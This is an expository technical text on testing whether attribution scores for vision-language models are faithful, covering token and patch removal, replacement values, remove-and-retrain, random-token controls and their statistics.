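Removing a patch from an image means putting something in its place, and the replacement can change the model's output. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of a photograph of a flatworm with black squares and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the result. Depending on which parts they covered, the network classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". A picture dotted with black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the squares and ignored what was left of the worm. In a necessity test, the changed classification would have counted as evidence that the covered pixels mattered.

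There are more ways to remove a patch in a vision-language model, because one can do it in the pixels, inside the encoder, or between the encoder and the language model. These methods differ in how much of the patch's information remains and in what they add to the input.

### Removal before the encoder

Overwriting a patch's pixels before encoding keeps the original content out of every token. But the patch still produces a token, and a black patch in a bright scene has sharp edges. A group of black patches that exactly covers a dog also leaves a dog-shaped outline, so the model might answer "Yes" to "Is there a dog?" from the shape alone.

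Grey patches have softer edges than black ones but the same outline. When Jain and colleagues replaced black with the dataset's average colour, a random colour, or random coloured noise, the convolutional network did about as badly. Blurring leaves no hard edges but removes less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it, and a model might be able to as well.

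A vision transformer can also run without the patch. Jain and colleagues cut the image into patches, added the position embeddings, and then dropped the unwanted tokens before the first attention layer. This removes the content without adding a black square, although the gaps in the positions still form an outline. On the flatworm, a small vision transformer still gave the right answer or a related one, "sea slug". InternVL-3.5 merges patches in 2 by 2 blocks, so one would have to drop whole blocks. One would also have to remove the object from both the tiles and the thumbnail.

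### Removal after the encoder

Removing a token after the encoder doesn't remove information the encoder has already copied into other tokens. In Darcet and colleagues' aircraft pictures, for example, removing every token over the aircraft could still leave its type encoded in an outlier token in the sky. If the answer stays the same, the aircraft's tokens weren't necessary to the language model, but its pixels may still have been necessary to the whole system.

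A vector of zeros seems the obvious replacement value, but it doesn't stay empty. In an attention step, the weight that a position gives to token $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp s_i}{\sum_k \exp s_k}$$

where $s_i$ measures how well the two match. In Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, a token of zeros has $s_i = 0$ in the first layer. Its term in the sum is therefore 1, not 0, so it takes up some attention and supplies nothing in return. It also matches all earlier positions equally well, so it collects a plain average of their contents. The next layer rescales every vector to a standard size. From then on, the zeroed token is a full-strength token made from a blend of the tokens before it.

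Average tokens, which researchers have used in experiments on LLaVA and InternVL, avoid this problem but tend to be too short. If all tokens have length $L$ and the average cosine similarity between two of them is $c$, the average of a large number of tokens has length $L\sqrt{c}$, which is half the normal length when $c = 0.25$. Length matters because each layer adds its result to the existing vector, and the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Scaling the average up to a typical length fixes this. The input is still unusual, since no photograph produces 50 identical tokens in a row, and the average token may carry some content typical of photographs.

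Deleting tokens from the language model's input needs no replacement value, but one has to decide whether to renumber the remaining positions. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled LLaVA's image tokens, the model could still name objects but could hardly draw boxes around them. Renumbering is therefore probably harmless when the model only has to name an object, but risky when it has to locate one.

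The last option is to block attention by setting $s_i$ to minus infinity, which makes the weight $a_i$ 0 and increases the other weights so that they still sum to 1. Doing this in every layer and for every other position is equivalent to deleting the token without renumbering. But if only the final position is blocked from attending to a dog's tokens, it can still get the information from the word "dog" in the question, which has already attended to them. That experiment tests only one route through the model, so it doesn't show whether the model needs the tokens.

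| Method | What survives of the removed content | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey pixels | Outline of the removed area | Edges and flat shapes |
| Blurred pixels | Colours and rough shapes | Out-of-focus areas |
| Dropping patches before the encoder | Outline, as gaps in the positions | An unusually short sequence |
| Zeros after the encoder | Whatever other tokens picked up | Tokens that fill with a blend of earlier ones |
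| Average token after the encoder | Whatever other tokens picked up | Many copies of one vector |
| Deletion or full blocking after the encoder | Whatever other tokens picked up | Gaps in the positions, or shifted positions |

Like the start of the path, the removal method depends on whether the claim is about parts of the picture, which are removed before the encoder, or image tokens, which are removed after it.

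### Missing evidence or a strange input?

All these methods produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If the output falls, the model may have lost evidence it needed, or it may handle unfamiliar inputs badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was evidently still there, but the original network couldn't use it. The new networks may have learned to use details that the original ignored, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much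 of the 76-point drop came from lost information and how much from unfamiliar images.

Blacking out patches can affect a network so much that the test becomes useless. Jain and colleagues tested four patch rankings on the same ResNet-50: LIME rankings from the network itself, from a second copy trained from a different starting point, and from a vision transformer, plus a random ranking. Removing the top-ranked patches changed the network's predictions at roughly the same rate for all four, so the test could not distinguish the network's own explanation from a random one. They then repeated the test on a vision transformer, dropping tokens instead of blacking them out. The transformer's own ranking changed the most predictions, followed by the ranking from a second copy of the transformer, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect.

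The transformer did better partly because of its design and partly because of the method of removal. With blacked-out pixels, it still did much better than the ResNet, but worse than it did with dropped tokens.

Other experiments on transformers are less encouraging. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches elsewhere in the scan, its prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A radiologist who relied on this test would conclude that the model had been using the healthy tissue.

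Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, removed pixels from three vision transformers' input images a tenth at a time, filling the gaps with each image's average colour. On several standard measures, random rankings scored about as well as some leading attribution methods. In one example, removing 30% of the pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether or not the order was random. Wu and colleagues suspect that confidence fell because the altered images were so strange.

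One proposed test is to remove each tenth of the ranked tokens on its own, leaving the other 90% of the image in place, and check whether tenths with higher scores cause larger drops in the model's output. Random rankings average zero on this measure. Removing fewer tokens at a time keeps the input closer to an ordinary image, but the test misses evidence duplicated across tenths.

### Retraining after removal

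Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem was to make the damaged images familiar. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked fraction in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
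5. Repeat for several fractions, training five networks each time.

Lower accuracy after removal means a better ranking. A check of this idea used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a useless ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

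Integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, where accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients had been removed.

These results are less damning than they look, because retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose a model recognises dinner tables by their forks, and a good heatmap highlights the forks. A new network trained on the same photographs without the forks can learn to use the plates and do just as well. The forks would then score as unimportant, even though the original model depended on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one they set out to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until all the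 redundant evidence is gone.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained network can also learn to predict the class from the mask, the pattern of removed tokens, when a fixed colour fills the gaps. For example, if removing the tokens that show a fork leaves a fork-shaped hole, accuracy may stay high because the ranking located the fork so precisely.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further bias that bears directly on integrated gradients. They compared removing random scattered pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same area from photographs of birds. Neither choice uses any information about the model, yet the retrained networks' accuracies were very different:

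| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a large missing region such as a head. ROAR therefore favours heatmaps that mark solid areas for removal. Smoothing a heatmap improved its ROAR result in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the kind of smoothing, although smoothing cannot add information about the model. Integrated gradients tends to produce speckled pixel maps, which may explain some of its poor results. Token scores already group pixels into solid patches, so those pixel results are weak evidence of how well the method ranks image tokens.

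Retraining LLaVA for every ranking and every fraction would also take an enormous amount of computing. Training one model on randomly damaged images and using it for every test takes less. Jain and colleagues tried this with half the patches missing. This training changed the ResNet's behaviour a great deal, but the vision transformer with dropped tokens behaved much as before, so they concluded that it didn't need retraining. The result supports dropping patches before the encoder. It is weaker evidence for removing tokens after the encoder, because a language model that always received 576 image tokens in training may not work as well when some are missing.

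### Repairing the input or the output

Other researchers have tried to avoid retraining by making the damage harder to detect. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills each missing pixel by interpolating from its neighbours and adding some noise, which made it much harder for a second network to distinguish the original pixels. In experiments with eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, results with and without retraining agreed well enough for the paper to drop retraining. However, the bias towards smooth heatmaps remained. Song and colleagues found that smoothing helped in 76 or 78 of 81 comparisons on this test too. Interpolation also seems a poor choice for tokens that have left the encoder, because their neighbours may contain the information that the test is meant to remove.

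Sridhar and colleagues correct the output instead. If $z$ is the list of logits from an ablated input, they replace it with

$$z' = Wz + b$$

and choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected logits reproduce the model's answers to the intact images as well as possible. The model itself doesn't change. For $m$ possible answers the correction has $m^2 + m$ numbers, so a yes/no question needs only six. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of missing patches, because the bias grows with the damage. The method reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did.

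They measure bias by how far ablation shifts the overall frequency of each answer, but some of that shift is legitimate. When random black patches happen to cover a tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer. A correction that restores the original frequency of "tumour" may therefore also hide some real loss of evidence.

### Do different replacement values favour different methods?

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested this on a larger scale. They computed 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 with a range of attribution methods, then drew deletion and insertion curves with 11 replacement values, including zeros, average and random colours, two kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. They did the same for a vision transformer with 6,000 explanations and nine replacement values.

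In both networks, the ranking of the methods on the deletion test changed a great deal with the replacement value. Someone could often have made a particular method win by choosing a replacement value that suited it. The ranking on the insertion test was stable for the ResNet and somewhat less stable for the transformer. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area as a more stable measure, but this didn't solve the problem for the ResNet.

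The insertion test's stability is only limited reassurance. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal response to it with its responses to ordinary images. About 80% of the insertion area came from steps where the images were very unusual, whereas most of the deletion area came from more ordinary ones. An insertion curve starts with the whole image replaced, so a method can score well by first revealing whatever most quickly makes the network respond as it would to an ordinary image.

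They also found a trade-off, in that the replacement values that removed the most information produced the strangest images. Even a completely replaced image wasn't neutral, since the ResNet confidently assigned it to some class for most of the replacement values they checked. An equivalent check for a vision-language model, which is easy to run, is whether it still prefers "Yes" or "No" after all the image tokens are replaced.

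Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator has the same trade-off. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a heatmap correctly highlights the snow and the generator replaces it with more snow, the evidence is restored and the classifier's answer doesn't change. They propose searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer and using its pixels as the replacement values. This gave a better balance than the standard choices, but every model needs its own image.

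### When the replacement value is also the baseline

Integrated gradients has a built-in advantage when the test replaces tokens with the values from its own baseline. This is easiest to see in a linear model, $F = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. With baseline values $x'_i$ and replacement values $r_i$,

$$\text{score of } i = w_i (x_i - x'_i) \qquad\qquad \text{drop when } i \text{ is removed} = w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

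If $r_i = x'_i$, the scores equal the drops exactly, and no other ranking can have a smaller deletion area.

If a model outputs the weighted sum of two tokens with values 2 and 3 and weights 2 and 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 scores them 4 and 3. Replacing each token with 0 lowers the output by the same amounts, so the scores rank the tokens correctly. Replacing each with 1.5 lowers the output by 1 and 1.5, so the correct ranking is reversed. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 1.5 would give this ranking.

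Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients has an advantage when removal sets values to zero, though several other methods share it. They also claim that ranking by the plain gradient is best when removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, but this seems to be a mistake. Such noise raises each number by 1/2 on average, so reversing the gradient's order lowers the output fastest. Either way, the best order no longer depends on the input values, and integrated gradients loses its advantage.

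Real models aren't linear, so using the same value for the baseline and the replacement doesn't guarantee a perfect result, but it can hide a mistake. In the earlier network with one pixel and the output $1 - x$, a black pixel wrongly scores 0 against a black baseline. Replacing the pixel with black doesn't change the output, so the test appears to confirm the score. Replacing it with white lowers the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the score is wrong.

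Using the baseline value to replace removed tokens still has an advantage. By completeness, the scores then sum to the full drop in the model's output when all tokens are removed, which is the same total drop that the test measures. This suits the narrow question of whether the scores predict the effects of that particular ablation, but it is unfair when comparing against methods that have no baseline or a different one. The simplest precaution is to repeat the test with at least one replacement value that differs from the baseline.

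### The same answer by a different route

Another weakness of tests that measure only the output is that, even with a reasonable replacement value, an altered image might produce the original answer through internal activity that had little to do with the original prediction. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) deliberately built a method that does this. It adjusts a heatmap until revealing its highest-scored pixels first raises the target output as much as possible. A constrained version blocks any adjustment that would push the network's internal values further from those for the intact image.

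They compared the two versions with existing methods on DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer. In the table, internal similarity is the cosine similarity between the last attention layer's outputs for the partly revealed image and the intact image. Internal difference is the mean squared difference between those outputs.

| Ranking | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Internal similarity | Internal difference |
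|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unconstrained | 0.844 | 0.184 | 0.826 | 0.260 |
| Constrained | 0.609 | 0.165 | 0.918 | 0.116 |
| SLOC | 0.596 | 0.175 | 0.858 | 0.189 |
| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.061 | 0.861 | 0.193 |

The unconstrained heatmaps had by far the largest insertion area and the least normal internal activity, though the gap in similarity between them and the existing methods is fairly small. Zhang and McMillan also masked the tokens that had mattered most to the intact prediction and measured how much of the insertion area remained. The unconstrained heatmaps kept 45%, about the same as SLOC (46%) and AttnLRP (47%), while the constrained version kept 40%.

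The clearest evidence comes from a test on an all-black image. Zhang and McMillan used the method to optimise a mask that would make the network predict each of 999 classes in turn. The mask could only mix black with the replacement value. The unconstrained version succeeded for 99.5% of the classes in DeiT-Small, and the constrained version for 0.1%. Using the mask alone, the unconstrained optimiser could create patterns that the network classified as almost any requested class.

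Integrated gradients can't exploit the test in this way, because its scores aren't adjusted to suit the test. Its pixel rankings can still lead to strange images. Zhang and McMillan tested it only on convolutional networks, where on ImageNet it had the best deletion area of all the methods and the worst insertion area. On VGG16, for instance, the deletion area was 0.039 and the insertion area 0.098. The internal similarity of its partly revealed images was 0.26, lower than the 0.34 of the unconstrained heatmaps. Scattered pixels are a likely cause, since removing them disrupts a network quickly but revealing them doesn't show a recognisable object. Judged by deletion area alone, integrated gradients would have looked like the most faithful method in the comparison.

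## What does a random-token control show, and how should it be built?

Any ablation can lower a model's output just by making the input strange, so a necessity test needs an estimate of that general damage. Repeating the ablation with the same number of randomly chosen tokens provides one. Suppose removing the 46 top-ranked tokens lowers the output from 4 to −0.5. If removing 46 random tokens lowers it only to 3.7, general damage explains very little of the drop. If removing random tokens lowers it to −0.3, the top-ranked tokens are barely more necessary than random ones.

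The evidence for a ranking is therefore its excess over the random-token control. Let $S$ contain the $k$ top-ranked tokens and let $R_1, \dots, R_B$ be random sets of $k$ tokens. As before, $F_{-S}$ is the output without $S$ and $F_S$ is the output with only $S$. Then

$$\text{necessity excess} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} F_{-R_b} - F_{-S} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency excess} = F_S - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} F_{R_b}$$

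The intact score cancels because both ablations start from it. If the output is 3.5 with only the 46 top-ranked tokens and 3.1 with only random ones, the sufficiency excess is 0.4, which is barely better than chance. The same 46 tokens have a much larger necessity excess in the first case above, 3.7 + 0.5 = 4.2.

Both excesses are zero when $k$ is 0 or equals the number of image tokens, because only one set of that size exists. Between these sizes, random sets share more tokens with $S$ as $k$ grows, so excesses at different sizes aren't comparable.

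### How much of an object do random tokens hit?

Suppose an object covers 46 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, about 8% of the picture. A random set of 46 includes any given token with probability 46/576, so the average number of object tokens in it is

$$46 \times \frac{46}{576} \approx 3.7$$

The standard deviation is about 1.8, and nearly all draws remove between one and seven object tokens. Removing a random set leaves about 42 of the object's 46 tokens in place, and the chance that it removes half of them is less than one in a trillion. Random removal would have to take out half of the image to remove half of the object on average.

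Scattered random tokens are therefore a weak control when testing necessity. A ranking that puts even half of its 46 tokens on the object removes far more of the object than any random draw will, so the ranking should easily beat this control if the model uses the object at all.

Random tokens are much harder to beat in a sufficiency test. About 98% of random sets contain at least one object token. If any single object token were enough for the model to answer "Yes", about 98% of random sets would be sufficient, and no ranking could do noticeably better. Random sets also include tokens from the rest of the picture, which helps if the model uses the object's surroundings.

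Random sets also benefit because the encoder mixes information between tokens, so a surviving token can contain information from its missing neighbours. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied image classifiers that report how much evidence each part of an object contributes. When they replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, existing models still assigned that part 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image.

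### How little random removal can cost

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet photographs into a 14 by 14 grid and blacked out random patches. With half of the patches gone, a small transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of the photographs correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, classified only 0.1% correctly. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches gone. The black squares themselves probably caused much of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. Because the effect of random removal depends on the model and the replacement value, the control has to use the same model and replacement value as the main test.

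Research on making vision-language models faster provides more recent evidence. Image tokens take up most of the model's input, so many researchers have tried to save computation by discarding, or pruning, the less useful ones. They usually report how well the model does with the remaining tokens, which tests whether those tokens are sufficient.

*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao et al., 2025) compares several pruning methods with random selection in LLaVA-1.5-7B. FastV, a well-known method, keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the last word of the prompt. The table shows each method's average score on eight benchmarks as a percentage of the model's score with no tokens removed.

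| Selection | 144 of 576 tokens kept | 64 of 576 tokens kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| FastV, choosing within windows | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| FastV reversed (least attention) | 70.8% | 61.8% |

FastV's sufficiency excess is −5.2 points with 144 tokens and −10.9 with 64. With 144 tokens, a random selection preserves 95% of the score, so even a perfect ranking could gain only about 5 points, unless removing distracting tokens raised the score above the intact one. If the model loses only 5% of its score without 432 random tokens, it will probably lose almost nothing without 46. The control then subtracts close to zero, so the necessity excess is nearly the whole drop from removing the top-ranked tokens.

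These percentages overstate what the random tokens contribute, because the model can answer some questions without the image. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the score was 69.5 with all the tokens, 66.8 with 64 random ones and 60.8 with the 64 that FastV ranked lowest. On POPE, which asks whether objects are in the picture, random selection lowered the score more, from 85.9 to 70.4. Using the output with no image tokens as the baseline for the retained share, as defined earlier, avoids crediting the random tokens with what the model can answer from the question alone.

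Randomly removing tokens lowers scores much more when the answer depends on small details. In *What Kind of Visual Tokens Do We Need?* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), removing a random 90% of LLaVA-NeXT-8B's tokens lowered its score on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 65.4 to 60.6. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in photographs, the score fell from 65.4 to 31.7, and on scanned documents it fell from 78.2 to 27.6. Scores for drawing boxes around objects also fall sharply. Wen and colleagues found that with 78% of the tokens removed, random selection preserved only 23.2% of LLaVA-1.5's intact score, and FastV preserved even less, 18.8%.

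The result of a random-token control also depends on the layer where tokens are removed. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed tokens at different depths in the language model. They measured the information in an image token by comparing the probability of the right answer when only that token was left with the probability when none was left. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, existing pruning methods kept more of this information than random selection in the early layers, but random selection overtook all of them by layer 14. By layer 16, the image tokens held almost no information, and removing all of them hardly changed the score on MME, a general benchmark, presumably because the text positions had already absorbed what they needed. A ranking that ties with random selection at layer 16 may therefore still be good, because the choice of tokens hardly matters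 there.

### Why do designed rankings lose to random tokens?

Wen and colleagues attributed much of FastV's poor performance to position bias. Across 8,910 POPE examples, it strongly favoured tokens late in the sequence, which come from the bottom of the image. Their modified version selects a fixed number of tokens from each window of the image. This change alone recovered 3.4 points with 144 tokens and 9 points with 64. The original attention scores were evidently informative, but selecting the highest-scoring tokens overall left parts of the image uncovered.

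Jia, Tang and Yang (2026), in *S2Prune*, found a similar bias in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two attention-based rankings placed nearly 58% of their chosen tokens in the edge region, which makes up about 30.6% of the image. The pattern persisted over 1,000 examples with different images and questions, so the content of individual images can't explain it. An evenly spaced grid of 64 tokens, which ignores the image and the question, beat random selection on four of five benchmarks. Spreading tokens evenly therefore helps in itself, and a ranking can do better or worse because of where its tokens fall, however good its scores are.

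Random selection doesn't always beat designed methods. Peng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?*, tested eight designed methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and report that six did worse than random selection with two-thirds of the tokens removed. One of the six, DivPrune, which chooses tokens that differ from one another, averaged 49.0 against 52.3 for random selection. But DivPrune scored only 12.3 on a Chinese-language benchmark, where random selection scored 41.6. Without that benchmark, DivPrune has the higher average, 55.1 against 54.1. DivPrune also beat random selection at every tested token count in InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With a third of the tokens kept, it averaged 69.5 against 64.7 in InternVL3-8B and 59.8 against 57.5 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

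None of these methods ranks tokens by integrated gradients, and pruning tokens in a way that works for many questions is harder than ranking them for one answer. The results are mainly evidence of how well a random set of tokens can perform.

A random set of tokens can be far from the best set of its size, and so can a set chosen by a ranking that beats random. Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, searched for a set of tokens that would help Qwen3-VL-4B answer many questions about the same image. They built each set one token at a time, always adding the token that most increased the probability of the right answers to a sample of practice questions. With 20% of the tokens, three runs averaged 93.4% of the intact score on questions that the search had not used for scoring, compared with 83.5% for the best existing method.

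Random selection may also do well because the questions are too easy. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) suggests that some benchmark questions need so little detail that a model can answer them from a shrunken picture. It proposes testing methods on the questions that a model gets wrong when the picture is shrunk, where more advanced methods do clearly better than shrinking. This is a sensible way to find harder questions, but shrinking scores 0% on them by construction. Similarly, if one kept only the images where a random token set gave the wrong answer, a second random set would look like an improvement. A random-token control should therefore use one group of random draws to select the images and another to make the comparison.

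### Stricter controls

A ranking can beat scattered random tokens for reasons unrelated to the evidence the model used. For instance, its tokens may be next to each other, have unusually long vectors, or lie in the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to place their subjects. Each explanation needs its own control.

| Control | How to build it | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous block | Remove a solid block of $k$ tokens at a random place | Any large hole would do the same damage |
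| Shifted mask | Move the exact shape of the top-ranked set elsewhere | The shape of the hole matters, wherever it is |
| Norm-matched tokens | Draw random tokens with similar vector lengths | Removing long vectors disrupts the model |
| Position-matched tokens | Draw equally many tokens from each zone of the image | The ranking only favours certain places |
| Lowest-ranked tokens | Remove the $k$ tokens at the other end of the ranking | The order of the scores contains no information |
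| Object tokens | Remove the tokens inside a human-drawn mask | The ranking adds nothing to knowing where the object is |

A contiguous block is usually the most important control to add when testing necessity, because the tokens over an object are contiguous too. Suppose an object covers a 7 by 7 square near the middle of LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid. A block of the same size can go in 18 × 18 = 324 places. It misses the object entirely in 155 of them and removes at least half of the object in 29 (9%). Scattered tokens essentially never remove that much of it. The block control therefore includes both harmless removals and very damaging ones.

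The comparison should include blocks that overlap the object if it tests whether the ranking gives a better location than chance would. It should use only blocks that miss the object if it tests whether any hole of that size would have the same effect. In either case, randomly placed blocks cover the middle of the image more often than the edges. A token well away from the edges falls inside 49 of the 324 blocks, but a corner token falls inside only one.

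The size of the removed regions matters for image classifiers. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out cells of a coarse 4 by 4 grid, transformers lost much of their advantage over convolutional networks. They suggest that removing large regions can eliminate every clue to what an object is.

A shifted mask also preserves the outline, which is useful when the shape of the hole might suggest the object. But moving a mask away from a central object usually moves it towards the edge, where there may be only sky. Using the top-ranked tokens from another photograph with the same grid avoids some of this problem, because they reflect the positions and shapes the method tends to select but don't depend on the current image.

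Matching random tokens to the top-ranked ones by norm matters for integrated gradients because a zero baseline tends to give long vectors high scores. One can sort the tokens into ten groups by length and draw as many random tokens from each group as the top-ranked set has in that group. Jiang and colleagues found that the lengths of object and background tokens overlap heavily in LLaVA-NeXT, so there should usually be enough tokens to draw from. But length still affected their results. When they removed 70% of the tokens, keeping the longest gave a TextVQA score of 53.6, compared with 49.5 for keeping random ones. If a ranking beats unmatched random tokens but ties with norm-matched ones, its advantage may come entirely from vector length. The control works poorly when the image has only a few very long tokens and the top-ranked set contains most of them, since every matched draw must then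 reuse the same ones.

A ranking's top tokens can outperform its bottom tokens and still do worse than tokens chosen at random. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens by attention and blocked the links between selected image tokens and the text. Blocking the lowest 90% made little difference, while blocking the top 10% cut the TextVQA score by more than half. This is strong evidence that the order matters in this model, although other image tokens could still use information from the blocked ones. But FastV's top 144 tokens also preserved 19 points more of the score than its bottom 144, and FastV still lost to random selection. The lowest-ranked tokens can be an exceptionally bad set, which makes the top-ranked ones look good by comparison.

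With signed integrated-gradients scores, removing the lowest-ranked tokens may raise the output, which widens the gap between the effects of removing top-ranked and bottom-ranked tokens. Tokens with scores near zero are better for comparing important tokens with unimportant ones.

For questions about an object, removing the object's tokens is a strong comparison, and the main test should remove the same number of top-ranked tokens. If removing the object tokens does more damage, the ranking has missed some of the evidence on the object. If removing the top-ranked tokens does more, the model probably also uses something outside the object. This comparison shows whether the scores improve on an outline of the object, but it isn't a standard of faithfulness. Drawing random tokens only from within the object is a narrower test of whether the ranking separates the object's important tokens from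 its other ones.

### How many draws, and how many images?

A single random draw may be unusually harmless or harmful, so the control needs repeating. For one image, let $D(S)$ be the drop in the output when the top-ranked set is removed, and $D(R_b)$ the drop for random set $b$. The permutation p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets with } D(R_b) \ge D(S)}{1 + B}$$

The 1 in each place counts the top-ranked set itself. If the ranking were no better than chance, $S$ would be another random set, so its drop would be equally likely to take any place among the $B + 1$ drops and would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$.

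With three draws, the p-value therefore can't go below 1/4, however large the drop is. The minimum is 0.05 with 19 draws and 0.01 with 99. If 4 of 99 random sets do at least as much damage as the top-ranked set, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. For sufficiency, the p-value uses the number of random sets that preserve the output at least as well as the top-ranked set. Each draw takes one forward pass, so 99 draws need about as much computation as a 50-step integrated-gradients calculation.

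A small p-value means only that token sets drawn the way the control draws them would rarely do as much damage. If the control draws scattered tokens, almost any solid block over the object could reach p = 0.01. A control that uses blocks, shifted masks or matched tokens is more informative because it compares the top-ranked set with more plausible alternatives. Using the difference between two logits as the output also helps. If the test measures only whether the answer flips, most sets give the same result, and each tie with the top-ranked set raises the p-value.

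Testing many images or set sizes produces some small p-values by chance; among 100 images, about five would reach 0.05. Picking the best result for each image causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues blocked between 10% and 90% of the image tokens in steps and counted a question as correct if any setting gave the right answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on RealWorldQA rose from 55.6% to 61.6%. They present this as a measure of potential gains, which is fair, but random masks would also benefit from several attempts, so a random control needs the same number of attempts.

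Three random draws per image can be enough to support a claim about many images. If the ranking were no better than chance, the top-ranked set would do more damage than all three random sets in about 25 of 100 images. If it did so in 60, chance would be a very poor explanation, even though no single image could reach a p-value below 0.25.

For the average excess, the variation between images and the variation between draws have different effects. Suppose each of $N$ images gets its own $B$ random sets. If $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ is the standard deviation of the true excess between images and $\sigma_{\text{draw}}$ is the standard deviation between draws for the same image, the standard error of the average is

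$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{draw}}^2 / B}{N}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 between images and 1 between random draws for the same image. With 100 images and three draws each, the standard error of the mean is 0.21. Using 99 draws per image takes 33 times as many random runs but only lowers the standard error to 0.20, whereas using 400 images with three draws each lowers it to 0.10. Adding images is therefore more useful for a claim about the model. Adding draws helps when the claim is about a single image.

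The spread of averages across random seeds understates the uncertainty about how the result would carry over to other photographs. In this example, averaging over all 100 images with each of five seeds would give a spread of about 0.1, half the real uncertainty. Treating the 300 runs as 300 independent observations also understates it, because three draws from one photograph don't provide as much information as three photographs. Resetting the random seed before every image removes tokens at the same positions in every photograph, so an unlucky choice affects all of them.

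Cho and colleagues report variation between images separately from variation between runs of their search. To estimate the first, they resampled their images 10,000 times, keeping the results of the competing methods paired so that a difficult image counted against both. They resampled whole images rather than individual questions because several questions often concerned the same image. Three runs of the search with different seeds gave scores between 91.9% and 95.95% of the intact score. That range shows how much the result varies with the seed, not how much it would vary with new images.

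### Randomising the model's weights

A different control keeps the attribution method the same and compares the trained model's scores with those for a copy whose weights have been replaced by random numbers. If the two heatmaps look alike, the heatmap can't depend much on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Insensitivity to the model's weights is still a concern for vision transformers. Tomczyk and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of explanations computed after training, and report that their own classifier's explanations pass the test.

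Passing a weight-randomisation test doesn't show that the ranking is right. Multiplying every integrated-gradients score by −1 would reverse the ranking, but the new scores would depend on the weights exactly as much as the old ones, so they would pass whenever the originals did. A random-token control would probably expose the reversal. Conversely, the evenly spaced grid that beat random selection in Qwen2.5-VL-7B passes a random-token control for sufficiency but completely fails weight randomisation, because it doesn't use the model and would be identical if the weights were random.

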